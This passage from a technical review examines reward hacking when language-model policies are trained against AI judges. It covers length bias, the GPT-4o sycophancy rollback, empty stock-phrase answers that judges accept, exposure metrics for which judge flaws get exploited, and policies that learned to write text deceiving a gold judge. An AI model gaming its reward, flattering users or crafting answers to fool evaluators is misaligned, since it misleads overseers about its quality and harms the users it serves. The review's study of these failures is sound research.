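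Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow with $\log(pM)$. In the example, that means about 7.6 nats for the smaller dataset and 9.9 for the larger. Since nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset, this result is more useful for deciding how fast to raise a budget than where to set it.

The matching lower bound shows how close a policy can get to the ceiling. The researchers compare every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers to get a full ranking, and the policy then picks the best admissible answer its KL budget allows. This achieves a gain of the same form, with $\log(p\sqrt{2M})$ in place of $\log(1+2pM)$, up to a constant factor. Noisy labels don't change the form, because each answer takes part in many comparisons and its share of wins becomes reliable. When $M$ and $K$ are very large, the two bounds differ by a factor of at most about $\sqrt{2}$. They are further apart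 in the example, where $\log(p\sqrt{2M})$ is only 1.5 for 100,000 comparisons, so the 3.9 is an upper limit rather than a prediction.

Under this law, the ceiling is flat beyond $K = \log(1+2pM)$, and nothing in the bound makes quality fall. The judge in the lower-bound construction can't be over-optimised, because it scores each answer at its expected gold reward given the labels. An answer with no evidence behind it gets the average score, $\mu$. Any policy's gold reward therefore equals this judge's score on average, so a larger KL budget can't lower quality. On this account, gains run out because data are limited, and quality declines because some judges give high scores to answers about which their training data carry little information.

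The model's most questionable assumption is that answers' rewards are independent, so a label on one answer gives no information about another. Real judges are useful because they generalise from the answers they were trained on to new ones. The parameter $p$, which measures how far prompts share answers, loosely represents this generalisation, but it would take an experiment to show that the formula applies to trained judges.

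For that experiment, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model of 70 billion parameters as the gold judge and models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion as proxies. Another model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold judge labelled 300 pairs per prompt. The researchers trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then applied best-of-$n$ to 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached at any $n$.

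The peak closely followed the predicted $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, against 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. For the two larger proxies, it explained 98.9% and 97.2%. The fit held when the researchers reweighted answers by the exponential of their score instead of picking the best one. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold judge's preference, the line still explained more than 94% of the variation. The fit also held even though the gold scores weren't normally distributed on the four prompts the researchers examined.

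The strongly diminishing returns look real, but the square root is less certain. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, which was not significantly different from the square root's fit. The two functions are almost linearly related over this range. With exact labels, the square root fitted the larger proxies better. The experiment also added comparisons by adding prompts, always 300 pairs at a time, so it can't separate the value of more labels from the value of more varied prompts. The researchers always took the best $n$ according to the gold judge, so they tested the data half of the law but not the KL half. Both optimisation methods chose among answers from a fixed policy, at distances of up to about 8 nats for best-of-n, so the law remains untested for reinforcement learning, which changes the policy itself.

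## Which judge errors a policy learns to exploit

A judge's mistake affects training only if the policy samples an answer that triggers it, because GRPO can reinforce only sampled answers. A flaw that looks serious in a test of the judge may therefore have no effect on the policy.

A list of a judge's flaws is a poor guide to which ones a policy will exploit. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that compares a policy's answer with a known correct one. The judge accepted answers made only of empty symbols in 24% of trials. Yet when they trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with this judge as a backup to a rule-based checker, they saw no exploitation. They suspect that the policy wasn't strong enough to find the flaw. Alternatively, the policy may have written such answers too rarely to learn to exploit it.

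Policies produce some kinds of answers that exploit judge errors far more often than others. Almost every group of answers varies in length, while an answer with no content may appear once in thousands of samples.

### Length and style

Many judges favour longer answers. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment on chat models by Singhal and colleagues, in which rewarding length alone reproduced most of the gains of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

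A learned judge can also favour shorter answers. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) corrected a judge's length bias by four different amounts, including none, and trained a policy against each version. Answers became 35% shorter with no correction and 34% longer with the strongest, and the other two versions fell in between. Neither change in length made the answers more correct.

Longer answers can bring other faults. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), training on rubric rewards raised a model's benchmark score from 22.8 to 24.6, but its answers grew much longer and it failed more of the criteria against made-up content. Penalising length can also cause problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues applied a per-token penalty to a reward model's scores. Answers became shorter, but the policy also expressed more confidence and got fewer trivia questions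 right. Without the penalty, neither its expressed confidence nor its trivia accuracy had changed.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately gave a judge stylistic preferences to find out how soon a policy would discover them. One judge scored answers against a rubric, and another added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature (certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format). The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on instruction following and health questions, with one feature per run. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to collect the bonus while its rubric score stalled or fell. This began at step 68 for blessings in health answers, but not until step 478 for self-praise in instruction following.

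Every feature earned the same bonus, so the differences in timing probably come from the policy. It generally learned features sooner if they already tended to appear in good answers, most likely because training on the rubric also made them more common. Self-praise, which appeared more often in poor answers, was the last feature the policy learned on both tasks. Wang and colleagues think that in the two runs without exploitation, the policy produced the feature too rarely to discover the bonus. Six onsets with one small policy are too few to establish what determines the timing. The policy that learned to praise itself scored 36.1 on the health benchmark, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus.

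### Flattery

Flattery, or sycophancy, means agreeing with users or praising them whether or not they deserve it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believes this signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

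The checks before release had the same weakness. None of the release evaluations measured sycophancy, and their results generally looked good. Trials with a small number of users relied partly on the same thumbs ratings, and those users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it. How much the thumbs ratings contributed to the sycophancy is uncertain, because OpenAI changed several things at once and calls its explanation an early assessment.

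### Wrong reasoning and empty answers

Fluent wrong reasoning can succeed when a judge doesn't check every step. The answer about Quincy's pictures was of this kind, a tidy solution with one bad sum. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, point out that a judge reduces an answer to a single score, so a valid proof and an invented one may score the same. Policies make such mistakes without any encouragement, so training has plenty of them to reward. (Wrong answers that persuade even strong judges come up in the next section.)

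If a rubric leaves out important kinds of failure, a policy can exploit the omission however carefully the judge applies the rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared a policy before and after training on a rubric with such gaps. Judges that applied the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without a rubric preferred the original.

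Answers with no content are the most extreme case. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports such answers from a training run that collapsed. A 72-billion-parameter judge compared each answer from a 7-billion-parameter policy with a reference answer. Answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the KL divergence from the original policy surged despite a small KL penalty. The researchers then gave the trained policy 5,000 other questions. In 94% of cases it replied only with the same stock phrase, which announces a line of reasoning. Almost all the other replies were variations of that phrase. The judge accepted about 90% of these replies.

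Nobody had planted the phrase. Solutions often begin with something like it, so the policy may only have had to learn to stop early. When Zhao and colleagues tested ten empty answers on several judges, the 72-billion-parameter judge accepted them 67% of the time on average, GPT-4o 15% and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 6%.

### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions for exploitation in one number. If the policy writes $N$ answers per training step, the exposure of a pattern is

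$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \mathrm{FPR}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that follow the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. Exposure is the number of rewarded answers of this kind to expect per step at the start of training.

In one of their runs, the policy wrote 256 answers per step, eight for each of 32 prompts. Its answers could include two patterns, a lone symbol and an empty opening phrase like the one in the collapsed run.

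| Pattern | Share of answers | Answers per step | False-positive rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone symbol | 2.46% | 6.3 | 69% | 4.3 |
| Empty opening phrase | 0.66% | 1.7 | 86% | 1.5 |

The policy exploited the symbol first, at step 40. It produced the symbol almost four times as often as the opening phrase, which gave the symbol the higher exposure. In a test of the judge alone, the opening phrase would look like the greater danger.

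The main experiment consisted of 36 GRPO runs with seven judges, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The judge could see the correct answer, and its verdict was the only reward. Lyu and colleagues first measured each judge's false-positive rate, or how often it accepted an answer it should have rejected, on 14 patterns with no mathematical content, such as symbols, gibberish and bare claims to be correct. They then fine-tuned the policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 of its own correct answers, replacing some with the patterns to control how often it produced each one. They call this step seeding. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the doses rotated across three starting policies so that every pattern received each dose once. Seeding changed how often the policy produced a pattern but not the judge's false-positive rate for it, so the researchers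 could separate the two factors.

The researchers recorded every exposure before training, then trained for 300 steps. They counted a pattern as exploited once the rate of wrong answers that fit the pattern and were accepted by the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

Exploitation occurred in 12 runs. In all 12, the pattern that the policy exploited first had the highest exposure, which is the false-positive rate multiplied by the rate of production. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 runs and the highest rate of production in only 2. In 5 runs it was highest on neither.

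These 12 runs share three starting policies, so they are not 12 independent tests. Six further runs, including the one in the table, are better evidence because each had its own starting policy. The researchers seeded only two patterns in each run, chosen so that exposure predicted one pattern while one of its factors predicted the other. The prediction from exposure was correct in all six runs. A judge's false-positive rates are also useful for predicting which patterns a policy exploits at all, with an AUC of 0.94 in the core runs, compared with 0.97 for exposure.

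Exposure also gives a rough idea of when exploitation will begin. If a pattern needs a certain number of rewards to take hold, doubling its exposure should halve the wait. The line that Lyu and colleagues fitted comes close to this:

$$\log t = 5.64 - 1.03 \log x$$

Here $t$ is the step at which exploitation begins and $x$ is the exposure. The line predicts step 138 for an exposure of 2 and step 67 for an exposure of 4. The number of rewards needed varies widely, since exploited patterns in the main runs had collected between 234 and 804 rewards when exploitation began. In the six further runs, exploitation began early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step, but always within the range recorded beforehand.

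In two repeated runs, the researchers added a rule rejecting the pattern that the policy had originally exploited. The policy began exploiting another pattern only slightly later than it had exploited the first, with a delay of 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

### Later takeovers

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts only which pattern the policy exploits first. In the run from the table, the policy began exploiting the symbol at step 40 and the empty opening phrase at step 50. By step 300, the phrase had replaced the symbol.

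The change happens because GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group. At first, most answers are real attempts at hard problems, and the judge accepts only about a fifth of all answers, so both patterns earn well above the average reward. Once almost every answer is a lone symbol, the average acceptance rate approaches 69%, and the symbol no longer earns an above-average reward. The opening phrase still does, because the judge accepts it 86% of the time.

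In six runs, a second pattern took over from the first, and each time the judge had a higher false-positive rate for the second. This can happen only if the policy is still producing the second pattern. In another run, the pattern with the higher false-positive rate had already disappeared from the policy's answers, so the first one remained. A flaw with low exposure before training can therefore still be exploited later in the run.

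### Why hard prompts matter

The difficulty of a prompt changes how much each accepted answer counts. Suppose a judge gives 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, and accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight. The mean reward is $q$. The standard deviation, if the averaging divides by seven instead of eight, is $\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}$. The advantage of an accepted answer is then

$$\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

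| Accepted answers in the group | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 of 8 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.54 | −1.62 |

If the judge accepts only one of the eight answers, that answer gets an advantage of about 2.5, compared with 0.54 for each accepted answer when the judge accepts six. (Dividing by eight instead of seven in the standard deviation gives the 2.6 mentioned earlier.) Most honest attempts fail on a hard prompt, so an empty answer that the judge accepts may be the only one rewarded, and training then pushes strongly towards it. On an easy prompt, correct answers are rewarded too, so an accepted empty answer gets a smaller advantage, and a rejected one gets a much larger penalty than it would on a hard prompt.

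To test this, Lyu and colleagues sorted the problems by how often the original policy had solved them in eight attempts. It had solved the hard problems once or twice and the easy ones five to seven times. All 12 runs with exploitation used the hard problems. In 7 of 12 matched pairs, the policy exploited a pattern on the hard problems but none on the easy ones. The policy did not exploit patterns on easy problems even when their exposure was as high as 9.4. The judges accepted the patterns equally often on both sets, so a difference in the judges' errors can't explain why the policy exploited them only on hard problems.

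A pattern gains ground on average only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the group's other answers. Its average advantage is proportional to

$$\frac{\mathrm{FPR} - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

For a pattern with a false-positive rate of 69%, this is about 1.2 when $q$ is 0.21, a typical value for the hard problems, and 0.1 when $q$ is 0.64, a typical value for the easy ones. Multiplying it by $\hat{p}$ gave a slightly better predictor than exposure, with an AUC of 0.99.

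The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference. The division by the standard deviation is only one cause. Without it, an accepted answer would still have about twice the advantage on hard problems, because the average reward is lower. This is awkward for developers, who have the most to gain from training on problems that the policy rarely solves.

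### Planted patterns and natural ones

Lyu and colleagues needed seeding because their policy hardly ever produced the 14 patterns on its own. Before fine-tuning, only 19 of its 174,760 answers matched any of them. Even if a judge accepted every match, the policy would get about one rewarded answer every 36 steps, some 70 times below the exposure of any pattern that a policy exploited first. Three runs without seeding showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The fitted line would put the onset later than step 10,000, though this extrapolates far beyond its data.

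Their results therefore concern the order in which a policy exploits flaws it can already reach, and leave open how often a policy reaches flaws without seeding. This can happen at moderate scale. The collapsed run of Zhao and colleagues involved no seeding and at most 120,000 answers, compared with 76,800 in each of these runs. Huang and colleagues, also without seeding, saw a policy start to exploit a fine-tuned judge after about 450 steps, although that judge was more accurate than the one it was built from. Fine-tuning data may also make flaws reachable. Lyu and colleagues cite a study of coding tasks in which exploitation made up only about 1% of the fine-tuning examples but returned during reinforcement learning.

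Measuring exposure requires a list of patterns to look for, and all of these tests used one small policy. Some newer judges accept fewer empty answers. A 35-billion-parameter judge released in 2026 accepted the lone symbol on 85% of problems, but no other pattern on more than about 3%. A 27-billion-parameter judge released the same year accepted no pattern on more than 1.5% of problems. Long-windedness, flattery and fluent mistakes are harder to count because they vary by degree and ordinary answers contain them from the start.

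## Training against larger judges and judges that reason

A judge that rejects every empty answer can still accept fluent mistakes, so tests with planted patterns can't show how much a better judge helps. Measuring that requires training runs in which only the judge changes, and three studies from 2026 report such runs. Their results agree that larger judges help, but conflict on whether a judge should reason before it decides.

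### How deep the exploitation goes

The Wang experiment that produced the answer about Quincy's pictures paired two policies, of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, with eight judges in 12 combinations. The judges were open models from three families (Qwen, Llama and OLMo), with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and answered Yes or No without reasoning.

Wang set each judge's threshold before training, then tracked the share of wrong answers it accepted. A judge that starts with a high false-positive rate has less room to get worse, so Wang measured the depth of exploitation as

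$$h = \frac{\mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FPR}_0}{1 - \mathrm{FPR}_0}$$

where $\mathrm{FPR}_0$ is the false-positive rate before training. A depth of 0 means that the judge is no worse than at the start, and 1 means that it accepts every wrong answer. The table gives the average depth over steps 101 to 150 for the smaller policy, which solved 33% of unseen problems before training.

| Judge | AUC before training | Depth | Problems solved at step 150 |
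|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1B | 0.76 | 0.99 | 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.74 | 0.98 | 9% |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 21% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.76 | 0.83 | 11% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 25% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.84 | 0.67 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.89 | 0.37 | 33% |

When trained against the smallest OLMo judge, the policy lost almost all its ability to do arithmetic, while the judge came to accept every answer. The policy trained against the largest Qwen judge solved as many problems as before, but the share of wrong answers that judge accepted rose from 16% to 47%.

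Judges with a higher AUC tended to be exploited less. Across all 12 combinations of judge and policy, the rank correlation between the judge's AUC and the depth of exploitation was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). That interval is too narrow because it treats combinations that share a judge or a policy as independent.

AUC leaves much of the variation in exploitation depth unexplained. Two judges had an AUC of about 0.70 on the larger policy's answers, but that policy exploited one to a depth of 0.98 and the other to 0.80. Judge size doesn't explain the rest, since depth ranges from 0.37 to 0.85 across the three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Within each family the larger judge did better, although the Llama and OLMo judges differ in release as well as size. Both policies are Qwen models, so the families might rank differently with another policy.

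Training against the judges never improved the policies much. The largest average gain on unseen problems at any point in training was under 4 percentage points, whereas training against the answer key had raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6). The study therefore measures how much damage results from training against a judge, but can't show how long a judge remains useful.

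A developer could easily have missed this, because the accuracy of the answers sampled during training rose in 11 of the 12 combinations. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the larger policy's sampled answers to unseen problems became 23 points more accurate in 50 steps. The accuracy of its most probable answer rose by only 3.5 points, which is within the margin of error. The policy had mostly learned to give that answer more often. The same thing happened early in training with the answer key as the reward, so it isn't a sign that the policy was exploiting the judge.

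The mistakes that the judges accepted were ordinary. Of the 220 that Wang examined, 127 began with a wrong plan, such as a missing step, and 54 began with an arithmetic slip. Arithmetic slips were no more common with weak judges than with strong ones, so the policies weren't specifically learning to exploit a weak judge's poor arithmetic.

### Larger judges delay the decline

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied general requests, which have no answer key. The gold judge, OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict those scores, then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, while the gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000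 other prompts.

When judges gave a score without reasoning, most policies eventually earned the maximum of 9 from the judge they were trained against, but their gold scores rose and then fell steeply. With larger judges, gold scores generally peaked higher and declined later, as Gao and colleagues had found with reward models, but they declined even with the 14-billion-parameter judge. Adding a KL penalty to that judge's runs didn't prevent the decline at any of the four strengths tried.

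Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, varied the size of both the judge and the policy on creative writing. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict which of two Reddit stories had more votes, and used it as the gold judge. It agreed with the votes on 79% of unseen pairs. They then used its preferences as labels to train judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

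The policies were trained with online DPO, which uses newly labelled pairs of answers from the current policy throughout training instead of a fixed set. Each version of a policy received an Elo rating based on how often the gold judge preferred its stories. A 400-point lead corresponds to ten-to-one odds of being preferred.

With judges that didn't reason, a 4-billion-parameter policy reached a peak rating of 1,488 when trained against a judge of its own size, 1,549 against an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,719 against a 14-billion-parameter judge. The policy therefore still benefited from a judge more than three times its size. The 231-point gap between the highest and lowest ratings means that the gold judge would prefer the higher-rated policy's story about 79% of the time. In a formula fitted to all the results for non-reasoning judges, doubling the judge's size added about 136 points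 and doubling the policy's size added about 176. These two figures are rough because the formula has six coefficients and was fitted to only 16 data points, each from a single training run.

The ratings of these three policies peaked between steps 420 and 460, near the end of the recorded runs, so the results don't show whether they would have fallen later. None of the three studies trained a policy against a judge with more than 14 billion parameters, and leading laboratories can use far larger models.

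### Judge quality or the gap between judge and policy

Another account of exploitation holds that what matters is how far the judge's ability exceeds the policy's, since a good judge may still be no match for a better policy. The account predicts that exploitation will come later and stay shallower when this capability gap is larger. Wang measured the gap as

$$\text{gap} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{judge's AUC}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{policy's accuracy}), \qquad \mathrm{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

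with both figures taken before training.

Two comparisons, chosen in advance, contradict the prediction. In the first, the smaller policy with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge has a gap of 2.40, and the larger policy with the 7-billion-parameter judge has a gap of 1.49. Yet exploitation reached a depth of one half after about 26 steps with the smaller pair and 90 with the larger, and it ended at 0.82 and 0.41. In the second comparison, which also used Qwen judges, the pair with the better judge again did better despite its smaller gap.

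The full set of 12 combinations doesn't settle which of the two explanations is right. Depth correlates at −0.30 with the gap and −0.69 with AUC, but the interval for the difference between these correlations extends to zero. The explanations are hard to tell apart because the design has only two policies, so the second term in the formula takes just two values, −0.71 and 0.45. Among judges paired with the same policy, the gap is AUC on another scale, so it ranks the judges in the same order.

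The account is also most worrying when the judge is weaker than the policy, a case the study barely covers. Its only judge smaller than the policy solved 58.5% of unseen problems, compared with the policy's 61%, so the two were about equally capable. Wang cites a debate study by Kenton and colleagues in which weakening a judge that was already weaker than the policy made exploitation faster. This fits both accounts, because weakening a judge both lowers its quality and narrows the gap.

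Raychev and colleagues offer some support for the gap account. When trained against a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned, policies of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters reached their highest gold ratings near the end of the run. The 4-billion-parameter policy's ratings peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy's around step 130. We would expect this if more capable policies find a judge's weaknesses sooner. But the largest policy also achieved the highest gold rating, and the pattern didn't appear with a judge of the same size that answered without reasoning.

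### Reasoning judges and the deceived gold judge

Liu and colleagues trained their reasoning judges in two stages. They first used distillation, training the judges to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning and score. They then used reinforcement learning to reward scores close to the gold judge's, and this second stage mainly reduced badly formatted output.

Policies trained against reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters didn't see their gold scores collapse. The scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, to very high levels. The researchers read the answers and found that the policies had learned to write text that ignored the request but still got high ratings from the gold judge and GPT-4.1.

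The gold judge's instructions already called for very poor marks for answers crafted to earn a high score, and revising them several more times didn't help. GPT-4.1 is the judge for Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained this way scored 89.6% on the benchmark's creative-writing prompts, just above the far larger DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2%, but only 39.1% on its harder prompts. A policy trained against a judge that compared answers in pairs scored 90.8% on the creative-writing prompts and 86.2% on the harder ones, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. The study's two Qwen policies didn't do as well on the benchmark.

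The researchers then varied how they trained the judges. The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | rise, then fall |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | rise, then fall |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | fail to reach high levels |
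| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | fail to reach high levels |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | very high, by deception |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | very high, by deception |

Distillation mattered most. Without it, policies exploited the reasoning judges much as they exploited judges that didn't reason, and the gold judge detected this. At 4 billion parameters, the judges with and without distillation differed by less than a point in agreement, but training against them gave opposite results.

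The gold judge wrote a rubric for each prompt, which raised agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 for an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge and from 87.8 to 89.7 for a fine-tuned one. With rubrics, the fine-tuned judge scored slightly higher than the best reasoning judge, but policies still exploited it.

Longer reasoning did help, as measured by the gold judge. The researchers distilled three versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge from reasoning of different lengths, averaging 43, 200 and 982 tokens per verdict. The three versions had agreement of 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3 respectively. Gold scores fell most severely with the shortest reasoning. The medium length gave better policies, but not as good as those from the longest.

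Liu and colleagues conclude that supervising a judge's reasoning can be critical. The deception suggests a less favourable reading of the same results, which is that distillation and longer reasoning made the judges better imitations of the gold judge, including its mistakes. A judge that has copied the gold judge's reasoning has probably copied its weaknesses too, so an answer that exploits one judge also exploits the other. A judge trained only on scores develops different weaknesses, and the gold judge gives low scores to answers that exploit them.

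### Why the studies disagree about reasoning

Raychev and colleagues found that judges that answered without reasoning usually produced better policies than judges that reasoned. Policies trained against the judges that didn't reason reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight combinations of judge and policy size. The exception involved the smallest policy, which had 0.6 billion parameters. The average lead over all eight combinations was 126 points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. In five of the eight, the lead was clearly larger than the uncertainty in the ratings.

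The two studies trained their reasoning judges differently. Raychev and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts, with no examples of reasoning to copy. Their judges resemble the undistilled ones that failed in the other study. They couldn't distil reasoning from their gold judge because it gives only a verdict. They tried distilling a 4-billion-parameter judge from another model's reasoning, but it agreed with the gold judge on only 64.7% of pairs, compared with 83.2% after reinforcement learning.

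Other work also suggests that training on verdicts alone leaves a judge's reasoning weak. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the share of a judge's correct verdicts that missed the main reason the chosen answer was better. For a 14-billion-parameter judge, training on verdicts raised this share from 20% to 29% on RewardBench 2, while accuracy barely changed. Rewarding sound reasons as well lowered it to 15%. The share changed much less for an 8-billion-parameter judge, from 25% to 26% with training on verdicts and to 22% when sound reasons were also rewarded. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and checked the judges against them, so these shares partly measure agreement with Gemini.

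A judge's unsound reasoning can also affect the policy trained against it. Lai and colleagues trained the same policy against two reasoning judges that were almost equally accurate on three benchmarks. The policy improved with one and deteriorated with the other, whose reasons were wrong far more often. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, likewise found that rewarding a judge's reasons as well as its verdicts led to better policies, including a 7% gain in creative writing. But they measured that gain on Arena-Hard-V2, where a policy can score highly by deceiving the judge.

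Poor training for reasoning explains why Raychev and colleagues saw no benefit from it, but not why reasoning judges did worse. The choice of gold judge could explain that. Their gold judge answers without reasoning, while the one used by Liu and colleagues reasons at length, and in both studies the judges that worked in the same way as the gold judge did better. Raychev and colleagues raise the related possibility that their gold judge and the non-reasoning judges share preferences inherited from the original Qwen3 models, but say their data can't test it. When they asked a different, much larger Qwen3 model to compare stories from the two kinds of run, it preferred those from runs with non-reasoning judges in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split.

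The length of training may also matter. The deceptive answers increased sharply only after 700 to 1,000 steps of at least 1,024 answers each, or more than 700,000 answers in total. The creative-writing runs lasted about 460 steps of 384 stories each, or about 177,000 stories. If a policy needs long exploration to find a deceptive strategy, these runs might have been too short.

Some other differences between the studies explain less. Raychev and colleagues used pairwise judgments, but a smaller pairwise experiment by Liu and colleagues also favoured the reasoning judge. That experiment used GRPO, so the switch to online DPO could still contribute. Comparing peak ratings instead of final ones doesn't explain the result, because policies trained against reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points after their peak, while the others lost 60. Reasoning may also help less with stories than with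 requests that have checkable requirements, but on fixed pairs of stories the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the others did. Any such disadvantage must therefore arise from the stories that policies write during training.

### Rubric rewards

With rubrics, researchers can count how many of a policy's gains are false. Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies on medical and science questions against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three frontier models from different companies then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and measured the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

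| Judge | Subject | Criteria wrongly marked as met before training | New credit that was false, during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | 10.3% | from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | 19.8% | from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The second pair of figures is much higher than the first because it covers only what the policy has just learned. A judge that is wrong about one criterion in ten can be wrong about most of the new credit it gives. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained against the weak judge peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained against the strong judge was still improving at the end.

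The strong judge gave about a seventh as much false credit, but it made the same kinds of mistakes in almost the same proportions. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion. This suggests that a better judge makes fewer exploitable errors, but of the same types.

The results also give little support to the gap account. With the weak medical judge, false credit started at about 39% and rose by about 25 points for policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

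Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same rise and fall in smaller policies, again with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Their gold judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another company that costs at least 20 times as much per token. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained on medical rubrics reached a gold score of 31.2% on HealthBench's hard questions around step 240. Its gold score then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

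Here too, larger policies didn't clearly suffer more. The table compares each policy's peak gold score with its average over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy | Medicine, peak | Medicine, later | Science, peak | Science, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |
| 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |

The 4-billion-parameter policy lost the most in both subjects, and the other two lost similar amounts.

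A stronger judge can't make up for gaps in a rubric. Even when Mahmoud and colleagues trained a medical policy with the strong judge, panel members that didn't see the rubric preferred the original policy on 78.4% of prompts. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. The way developers write rubrics also matters. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect judges, cites a comparison on HealthBench in which a policy trained with rubrics written using reference answers scored 35.9, against 32.0 for one trained with rubrics written without them.

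### What a gold score can still establish

Deception of the gold judge weakens some conclusions from gold scores much more than others. When a policy's score from its own judge rises and its gold score falls, deception of the gold judge can't explain the fall, because it would raise the gold score. The declines that Gao and colleagues measured, and those in the rubric experiments, therefore remain good evidence of exploitation. But a gold score that rises or holds steady could reflect better answers, more persuasive ones, or both. Even in a run with a clear decline, the measured peak may be too high and too late, because some of the earlier gains may have been false.

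Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in the gold judge would shift its whole curve up or down, so it couldn't make that curve fall while the training judge's curve rises. This is right, but they acknowledge that the argument doesn't cover a gold judge whose errors change as the policy changes. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the gold judge's errors changed in this way and hid the exploitation.

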